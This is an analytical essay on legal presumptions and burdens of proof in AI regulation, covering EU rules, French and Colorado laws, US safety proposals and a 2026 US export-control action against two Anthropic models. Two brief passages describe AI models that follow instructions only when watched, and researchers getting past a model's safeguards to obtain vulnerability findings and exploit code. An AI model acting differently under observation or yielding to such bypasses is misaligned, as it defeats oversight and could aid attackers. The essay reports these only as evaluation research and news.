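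Companies may also have evidence they do not submit. In the early 1990s, the EPA offered lower penalties to companies that admitted withholding studies about chemical risks. More than 120 companies sent in over 11,000 studies they should have submitted years earlier, as Sachs recounts. The law had required companies to report evidence of substantial risk but left them to judge which risks were substantial.

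An evidential burden on an AI developer would have the same problem. The regulator would need enough staff to read the test reports and a way to learn what the developer left out, such as protection for employees who report unfiled results or an amnesty like the EPA's.

### Presumptions that nobody tries to rebut

Six months after the forced-labour presumption took effect, no importer had asked for an exception, according to The Dispatch's *The Big Oversight Flaw for the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. Two years later, NOTUS found that officials had still not reported any exceptions to Congress, although the law requires them to report every one they grant. Customs had nonetheless released 4,573 of the 9,791 shipments it had stopped by then.

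Importers had obtained these releases by arguing that the presumption did not apply because their goods contained nothing from Xinjiang or a listed company. Lawyers told NOTUS that customs accepted weaker evidence for this argument than the statute requires for an exception, and officials did not think they had to report such releases to Congress. A congressional aide complained that lawmakers had wanted to "block all goods and then show us the exemption".

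The exception was probably unusable from the start for goods that did come from Xinjiang. Importers would need independent audits of factories there, and Chinese officials do not want to cooperate. Congress reversed the burden because customs could not get reliable evidence from the region, but importers could not get it either. In practice, the presumption bans those goods. Congress may well have been right to ban them, given how widespread the labour programmes are.

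Importers also had alternatives to rebutting the presumption. In a 2023 KPMG survey cited by CSIS, 45 per cent of companies with a stopped shipment said they had sent it to another country. The largest Chinese solar-panel makers set up separate production lines for America that use silicon from outside China. American buyers get panels that are less likely to involve forced labour, but the makers can still sell their other panels elsewhere. How much forced labour such a rule prevents therefore depends partly on whether other large markets adopt it. The European Union's ban on goods made with forced labour takes effect in 2027.

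Under Proposition 65, a business that puts up a warning sign or changes its ingredients can often avoid having to prove that exposure is low. Removing lead from a dish achieves the law's purpose without that proof. But a business may also put up a sign about a harmless exposure because a sign costs less than a scientific study. Customers then learn nothing and may start to ignore the signs that matter.

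A legislature therefore cannot judge a presumption by how often companies rebut it. Rebuttals might be rare because the trigger identifies dangerous products accurately, because the required evidence does not exist, or because companies have found a cheaper way to avoid the presumption. To tell these apart, a regulator would have to test some of the products that companies withdrew or changed, and ask companies why they did not try to prove their case. An AI developer facing a presumption based on computing power might train a model just below the limit, or release it only in countries without the rule, and the regulator would not learn from either response whether the model was safe.

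## Presumptions already written into AI law

Legislatures have written several presumptions into laws that govern AI, most of them in the European Union. These presumptions mostly determine which rules a company must follow, or who wins a lawsuit when nobody can explain what an AI system did. Few keep a product off the market. Some help regulators or injured people, and others help developers. The table also includes the EU's presumption about dominant online platforms, because it closely resembles one of the AI rules and companies have had more time to contest it.

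| Rule | Trigger | What the law presumes | Who must rebut it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | A use on the Act's list, such as recruitment | The system is high-risk | Developer | In force, but the duties for listed uses start in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The model has high-impact capabilities | Developer | Applies now |
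| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Compliance with an official standard | The product meets the requirements that the standard covers | Regulator | In force, but depends on the standards |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Size and number of users | The company is a gatekeeper | Platform company | Applies now |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Several, including a refusal to disclose evidence | The product was defective, or the defect caused the harm | Manufacturer or other defendant | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
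| EU AI Liability Directive | A breach of a duty of care that probably affected the AI output | The breach led to the output | Defendant | The Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| French copyright bill | A clue that makes use of a work plausible | The AI company used the work | AI company | Passed the Senate, waiting in the National Assembly |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Compliance with the law's specific duties | The company took reasonable care | Attorney general | Colorado repealed it in May 2026 |

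### Uses that count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the developers of high-risk systems, whom it calls providers, to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its intended use appears on a list that includes recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring.

A developer can avoid this classification if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is meant for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for unusual patterns in past human decisions, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. For example, a program that marks exams is high-risk, but one that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern may be exempt if a person reviews what it flags.

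A developer can overturn the presumption without anyone's permission, at least until an authority objects. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and give them to national authorities on request. An authority that disagrees must investigate before it can order the developer to follow the high-risk rules. It can also fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

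Article 6 does not specify who loses if the authority reads the file and remains unsure. Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, which would put the legal burden on the developer. But this matters only if the authority reads the file, and an authority with few inspectors could end up like the European Chemicals Agency, which for years examined the content of only a small share of registrations.

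The presumption cannot be rebutted if a listed system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them or predict their behaviour. This probably rules out an exemption for most tools that rank job applicants. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide to the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into several small models. Under the guidelines, a developer's marketing is also important evidence of what a system is for, so a clause in the terms of service that forbids high-risk uses will not help if the advertisements promote them.

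Nobody yet knows how often developers will claim the exemption. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties through an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's classification guidelines were still in draft at that point, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The delay did not cover the Act's transparency duties, which include labelling AI-generated content and took effect in August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

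### Models trained above a computing threshold

The AI Act has a separate presumption for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in July 2026, such a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold:

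6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

A model above the threshold counts as a model "with systemic risk". Its developer may still sell it, but must test it for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The rule covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a large weather-forecasting model.

The trigger is likely to become less accurate over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Those models keep improving while the threshold stays fixed, so a model that only just passes it may now be far behind the most advanced ones. Better training methods also let developers build capable models with less computing power, and some of these could fall below the threshold. The Commission must adjust the threshold when changes in technology require it,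 but the July 2026 text still has the original figure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how a developer can contest the classification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. With that notification, the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears a legal burden, because the Commission must reject the arguments if the developer does not demonstrate this.

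A developer whose model trails the leaders could have a good case that the model presents no systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present one. To show that its model lacks them, the developer could run the same tests on it and several leading models and submit the scores. A developer of one of the most capable models could not make this argument and would have to show that its model's specific characteristics prevent those capabilities from causing large-scale harm.

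The deadline makes rebuttal harder. Developers usually plan how much computing they will use before they start training, so they may have to notify the Commission before there is a finished model to test. At that stage they can offer only forecasts, perhaps based on smaller models. Article 52 allows a developer to request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but that provision mentions only models the Commission designated itself, not those classified because they passed the threshold.

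Still, a mistaken classification costs a developer less than a mistaken ban, because the developer pays for testing and reporting but doesn't lose the whole value of its model. *D*, the earlier formula's term for the loss from wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous, is therefore smaller, so both the legal burden and a fairly rough trigger are easier to justify.

### How online platforms contested a similar presumption

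The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that control access between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions. The company must have annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It must also run a service that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

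Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* explains that the Commission can accept a company's rebuttal at once, reject it at once or open a market investigation. In 2023 the Commission immediately accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser. After investigations, it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser or advertising service.

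ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued against being designated a gatekeeper. It said, among other things, that its market value came mainly from China and that many TikTok users also used rival platforms. The Commission rejected these arguments without a market investigation and designated it in September 2023. The EU General Court (2024) dismissed ByteDance's challenge, partly because TikTok had grown so quickly that it already had about half as many EU users as Facebook.

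These cases suggest that a company can rebut a presumption based on size in practice if there is good evidence about its actual position. Microsoft could compare Bing's users with Google's, and an AI developer can similarly compare test scores.

The General Court let companies raise any argument that relates directly to the thresholds or presumptions. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the court allowed the Commission to dismiss economic arguments about market definition or a platform's efficiencies. A regulator can therefore limit which arguments can rebut a presumption and still leave it rebuttable.

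The remaining dispute is about how strong a rebuttal must be. The Digital Markets Act requires arguments that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. In May 2026, ByteDance told the EU's Court of Justice that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). In October, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court to dismiss the appeal. His opinion is not binding, and the Court has yet to rule.

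Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require the company's arguments to have a "high degree of plausibility", which is more than doubt but less than near certainty. If they meet that standard, the Commission must open an investigation before it can reject them. Biondi also thought the company had to submit all its evidence with its notification. Schrepel notes that ordinary EU competition law instead requires the authority to prove its case and lets the company introduce new evidence in court.

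The AI Act uses the same phrase, "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but it seems to demand more. The developer must demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks, and the Act has no investigation stage for a developer that raises serious questions without settling them. If judges also applied Biondi's rule on timing to the AI Act, a developer that notified the Commission before training could not rely on test results it obtained afterwards. That would make little sense, since nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists.

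### An injury that nobody can explain

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps people who sue after a product injures them. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but Article 10 normally requires them to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

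Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an insulin pump sold in 2027, in which an AI model chooses each dose. One night the pump gives her much more insulin than usual. Her blood sugar drops sharply, and she has a seizure and breaks her hip. The manufacturer suggests that she entered the wrong details about her supper. She has hospital records and a list of doses on her phone, but she cannot see why the model chose that dose.

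Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the hospital records and list of doses should be enough. The manufacturer might then have to hand over the pump's logs, its test results and reports of similar accidents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. It can require the manufacturer to present complicated evidence in a form she can understand. The manufacturer can also ask for relevant evidence from her.

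Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- She shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as a rule limiting the size of a dose.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused her injury. The pump might have emptied its whole cartridge at once, for example.

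If she establishes a defect, the court must also presume that it caused her injury, provided the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For example, a seizure from low blood sugar is consistent with a fault that delivers too much insulin.

Her case is hardest if the manufacturer discloses everything and the evidence still doesn't explain the dose. The dose might have been high, but some patients with similar readings would have needed it. Article 10 has a further presumption for this situation, which applies if she faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or causation, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or causation she can't fully prove is likely. One example of such difficulty in the directive's preamble is a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. She might show that a defect is likely by finding that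 the same model usually chose a much smaller dose when her readings and meals were the same.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions but bears the legal burden of doing so. It could prove that she entered a meal she never ate, or run the model again with the correct information and ask independent doctors whether the dose was appropriate.

The word "likely" could cause problems in countries such as Ireland, where claimants normally have to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities. A claimant who can show that a defect is more likely than not has already met that standard and does not need a presumption. Irish courts may therefore have to decide whether "likely" sets a lower standard. The presumption has a clearer effect in Germany, where a civil judge normally requires proof much closer to certainty. A German claimant who could show a 60 per cent chance of a defect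 would ordinarily lose, but might win with the presumption.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not a discriminatory hiring decision or a wrongly refused loan. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence in some cases. The defence could matter for AI models whose dangers nobody knew how to test for. If the woman's pump had reached the market before the cut-off date in December 2026, her claim would fall under the 1985 directive, which has none of these presumptions.

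### Carelessness and malfunction

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped with some fault-based claims outside the Product Liability Directive, including claims against deployers. Its presumption of causality had three main conditions. The claimant had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the damage.

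Suppose a bank gave its loan-scoring system irrelevant data, contrary to the developer's instructions, and the system rejected a shop owner who could easily have repaid a loan. She would have had to prove that the bank misused the system and that the rejection cost her money. She would also have had to show that the data probably affected her score, but she would not have had to trace how. The bank could then have tried to prove that she would have received the same score anyway.

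For a high-risk system, the bank could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the shop owner had enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection herself. This condition limited the presumption to claimants at a real disadvantage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. The shop owner would now have to rely on national law, which may not let her recover this kind of loss.

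Hiller and Sewell proposed a presumption of AI malfunction in 2025. American courts already let juries draw a similar inference about ordinary products. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman's family blamed the refrigerator's wiring for the house fire that killed her, while the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the family take the case to a jury without identifying the exact defect, because their experts had offered evidence that the fire started in the refrigerator, not on the stove.

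A jury may decline to draw such an inference, but it would have to apply a presumption unless the defendant rebutted it. The difficulty for AI is deciding what should trigger the presumption. Refrigerators should not catch fire, so a fire that starts inside one is good evidence of a malfunction. But a chatbot that recommends a dangerous diet may be working as designed. A presumption of malfunction would be easier to apply to a system with a narrow job, such as the insulin pump. For a general-purpose model, a legislature would first have to decide which outputs count as malfunctions.

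### Whether an AI company used a copyrighted work

Copyright owners face a similar problem because they usually cannot inspect an AI company's training data. A Hungarian press publisher, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), advising the EU's Court of Justice in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, so he considered the questions about training inadmissible. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions, a use that is easier than training to detect from the answers.

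A French bill, the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), would make it easier to establish in any civil dispute that an AI company used a protected work. If a clue from the AI system's development, deployment or output made such use plausible, the court would have to presume it unless the company proved otherwise. According to a summary by the Sénat, France's upper house, the sponsors hoped to correct the imbalance in information and encourage AI companies to negotiate with copyright owners.

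In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), the Conseil d'État, which advises on French bills, found no constitutional obstacle. It reasoned that only the AI company has the relevant information, some of which may be a trade secret. It thought a single clue could be enough, such as a chatbot answer, a technical report or a fact that emerged in a foreign lawsuit. The company could respond with its own evidence or ask for a court-appointed expert.

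The Conseil d'État also stressed that the bill presumes only that the company used the work, not that it broke the law. EU law allows companies to copy online works for text and data mining if the owner has not opted out and other conditions are met. The judge must still decide whether this exception applies. Szpunar saw no unreasonable prejudice to copyright owners from AI training, which supports applying the exception. A French publisher could therefore benefit from the presumption and still lose the case.

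Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the bill would require AI companies to prove a negative. He thinks a company cannot show from a model's billions of parameters that a particular work was not used to train it. The objection is weaker if the company kept its training data, because it can search the data for the work. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from. A search might miss a translation or a passage quoted on another website, but the company does not have to find proof in the parameters.

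Rudoni's objection is stronger for a small company that built its product on someone else's model and never saw the training data. The Conseil d'État recommended letting claimants invoke the presumption against the model's developer as well as the company that built the product. It also pointed out that such a company can bring the developer into the lawsuit. That may be little help if the developer is abroad or has gone out of business.

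He also worries that resemblance alone could trigger the presumption, since works in the same genre often resemble each other. Much of the presumption's reach depends on what judges consider plausible. Similar plots in two detective novels are weak evidence of copying, but a chatbot that reproduces a page word for word has probably used the text somehow. The chatbot might have found the page online while answering rather than during training, so a court would still need to know which use it was presuming.

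Rudoni asks why France needs a presumption if a copyright owner can already ask the court to appoint an expert. The expert may be able to tell whether the company used the work, but if not, the copyright owner would lose without the presumption.

The bill's progress has slowed since the Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026. In June, the bill's wording was unchanged in the committee text of the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026). In the lower house, Bothorel (2026) proposed in *Amendement n°AC4* to delete the bill's only article, drawing on the French bar council's argument that EU law already harmonises this area.

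By November, members of the National Assembly had filed 110 amendments. The culture committee approved a compromise on 18 November, according to *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026). The far-right National Rally then filed a series of further amendments, which *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) described as an attempt to slow the debate. The Assembly ran out of time on 19 November before considering the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). If the Assembly later passes a different version, the bill will have to return to the Senate.

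### Presumptions that reward compliance

A presumption can also protect developers. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, regulators must presume that a product meets a legal requirement if it follows a harmonised standard that covers that requirement. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If a standard covers accuracy but not the quality of training data, the presumption does not apply to the requirements on data.

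This gives developers a clearer idea of what to do than a general instruction to make a system accurate or secure. But the presumption is only as reliable as the standard. Meeting a standard that requires a measured error rate is better evidence of accuracy than meeting one that requires a written accuracy policy. Regulators can still act if a high-risk system follows every rule but turns out to be dangerous.

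The standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Developers of general-purpose models can use an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a standard is available. Following the code is useful evidence, but the Act does not give it the same presumption as a standard, so a regulator does not have to disprove compliance.

Colorado's 2024 AI law similarly rewarded compliance. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, such as when a recruitment tool unlawfully disfavours older applicants. If the state's attorney general sued a company that had complied with the law's specific duties, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care. An employer using a recruitment tool, for example, generally had to run a risk-management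 programme, assess the tool every year and notify applicants.

The presumption probably changed less than its wording suggests, because the attorney general would ordinarily have had to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway. Companies mainly learned from it what would count in their favour. The attorney general could have rebutted it by showing, for example, that an employer completed its annual assessment but ignored a finding that the tool unfairly rejected older applicants. If the presumption could not have been rebutted, a company could have protected itself by completing the paperwork while continuing to discriminate.

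No court had a chance to apply the presumption. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

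The replacement mainly requires companies to document and disclose their use of automated tools in important decisions, and gives consumers some rights over those decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This leaves the presumption of reasonable care with no duty to apply to.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to wider concerns about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. The repeal is therefore not evidence that the presumption worked badly. CBS News (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both Colorado laws, described the original as "pretty aggressive". Employers that use AI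 to choose staff must still obey ordinary discrimination law, which never included Colorado's presumption.

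## Proposals to require proof of safety before an AI model is released

The EU's AI Act lets a company sell a model trained above the computing threshold if it tests the model and manages the risks. Some researchers want a stricter rule that would bar the release of such a model until its developer had shown it to be safe. Others want the government to have to prove that a model is dangerous before it intervenes. Most of the proposals that reached the US Congress in 2026 fall between these positions, requiring tests but limiting officials' power to stop a release. Congress had passed none of them by June 2026, when the US Commerce Department in effect forced the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after their launch. Much of the argument since then has been about what the government should have had to prove.

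### Making the developer show safety first

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name the disasters they want to prevent and set an acceptable risk for each. Developers would have to show that they keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread rise in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Similar rules already exist in nuclear regulation, where the designer of an American reactor must show that serious damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years on average.

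The case for this burden depends partly on how bad the harm could be and partly on how little anyone understands the technology. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk, so an accident-free record is not enough. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger space shuttle disaster and regarded the damage on earlier flights as a warning, even though those flights had ended safely.

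A developer could offer test results, or evidence about what happens inside the model or how it was trained. For example, testers might give the developer 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they detect that someone is watching, and ask it to identify those models while all 100 are behaving identically. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods they describe are at a very early stage.

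By the earlier formula, *D* / (*D* + *H*), a limit of 1 in 100,000 is right if the disaster would be about 100,000 times as bad as losing the model. A limit on risk does not settle the standard of proof. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a model's risk is one in a million and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a thousand. The developer has shown that the risk is more likely than not below the limit, but the average risk is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit. A law of this kind should therefore apply the limit to the average risk. It should also specify whether the limit covers one model or a whole year's releases, since twenty models that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 together carry a risk of about 1 in 5,000.

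Under the approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell describe, a regulator would enforce such a burden by vetoing releases, with or without numerical limits. Some campaigners would impose the burden before training starts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. No developer can satisfy that condition alone, however good its evidence, so the proposal would work as a ban rather than a burden of proof.

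### Making the government show danger first

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) proposes that the government should have to justify any restriction on a model that runs on an American developer's servers before imposing it. Officials would have to give the company written notice, time to respond and fix the fault, and a right of appeal. They would also have to show that people could not already get the same capability from a foreign model or a downloadable one. If people could, she argues, the restriction would add no security and would push users towards models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off.

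The point about alternatives fits the earlier analysis, in which wrongly approving a model does less harm if an equally capable one is already available. It also gives the government something practical to prove, because officials can run the same tests on other models. But if several companies release equally dangerous models within a month, each can defend its own by pointing to the others.

Maldonado also worries about the disruption caused by a sudden withdrawal. Hospitals, companies and researchers were using one of Anthropic's models when it went offline in June, and she expects careful buyers to respond by splitting their work among several suppliers. She adds that companies may report fewer vulnerabilities if the government responds to their disclosures with a recall. The disruption to users is a good reason to avoid abrupt recalls, but it is a weaker objection to a decision made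 before release, when hardly anyone depends on the model.

Distrust of officials is another reason to leave the burden on the state. The Cato Institute (2026) treated the June restrictions as an example of arbitrary power and called for legislation to constrain it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. He still thinks the president may need the power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

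These fears are mostly about officials' discretion, which is separate from who loses when doubt remains. An official who can block a model without publishing a standard can play favourites whichever side bears the burden. A developer has much less reason to worry about favouritism if an independent court applies published criteria, even when the developer bears the legal burden.

### Testing and publishing without having to persuade anyone

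A law can also make a developer test its models and publish the results without requiring it to convince anyone that they are safe. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly take this approach. They require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. None of these states requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

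In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general would have had to prove that risk in court, so even this version left the legal burden on the state. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

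California's law can still discourage a release indirectly. A large developer must follow the safety plan it publishes, so if the plan rules out releasing a model above some level of danger, the developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing one. But the developer writes the plan itself and can revise it if it publishes its reasons.

OpenAI's proposal *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would base a federal law on these state laws and override state rules about the same risks. It would add a compulsory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models and their safeguards by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. CAISI would recommend improvements but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.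 If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's plan places no legal burden of proof on safety on anyone, because nobody outside the company decides whether a model is safe enough. If CAISI found that a model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer could disclose the finding and release the model anyway. It would have strong reasons not to, including the publicity and the risk of lawsuits, from which OpenAI does not ask for blanket immunity. Those reasons are weakest for a company short of money or far behind its rivals.

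The deadline resembles the one in American drug law before 1962, except that the FDA could refuse a drug before the deadline passed. If a model is released automatically when time runs out, a government that dislikes the rule can defeat it by underfunding the evaluator, but without a deadline, an agency can block a model by doing nothing. A legislature could reduce both problems by letting the evaluator extend the deadline once, provided the evaluator explains in writing which tests remain.

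In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute said that transparency was not enough and asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent evaluations. The coalition did not specify whether the developer or the government should prevail if an evaluation is inconclusive. A standard that requires a developer to demonstrate low risk would put the burden of proof on the developer, while one that forbids dangerous models would normally leave it on the government.

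### What the US government did in June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The relevant section expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

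A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

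On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported either model or gave access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get hold of an item. Commerce regularly sends such private letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations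 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The military-intelligence regulation applies to certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it up. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. But Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the government's authority plausible, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon.

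An applicant for a licence normally bears the burden of proof, but Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, said the technique could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls.

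Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. It later ran the exploit task on eight other models, some much weaker, and all produced the same demonstration. This suggests the Amazon report was poor evidence of special danger, although it showed that people could get past one of Fable's safeguards. A neutral tribunal could have checked the claim by repeating the tests.

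On 26 June Commerce sent a letter that mentioned "significant progress" and let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, Commerce removed the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and CAISI had tested it. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious faults, and staff and computing power for joint research.

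Anthropic had therefore shown that it could fix one fault, which is much easier than showing that a model is safe. Its position resembled that of an employer in a British workplace prosecution, except that the government did not first have to prove that anyone was at risk. The government also never published what would count as an adequate response.

No court ruled on the letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case when access returned, as its law firm explains in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The company might have struggled to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of whether an agency had adequate reasons. A challenger would mainly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

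The government delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 June, explained that the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this a long-term practice because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. The general release followed in July, after the administration reportedly approved it.

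OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no formal decision to appeal. Conner argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the two episodes together amount to a licensing system. He also notes that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. A developer in this position can't tell what it has to show or how sure officials need to be, and it may have to do more than a published licensing rule would require.

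### Bills that would let the government block a model

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that Congress must create both a credible evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings. Officials who lack that power will use emergency laws written for other purposes, and they may act on unchecked evidence if there is no evaluator. The article recommends a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and judicial review.

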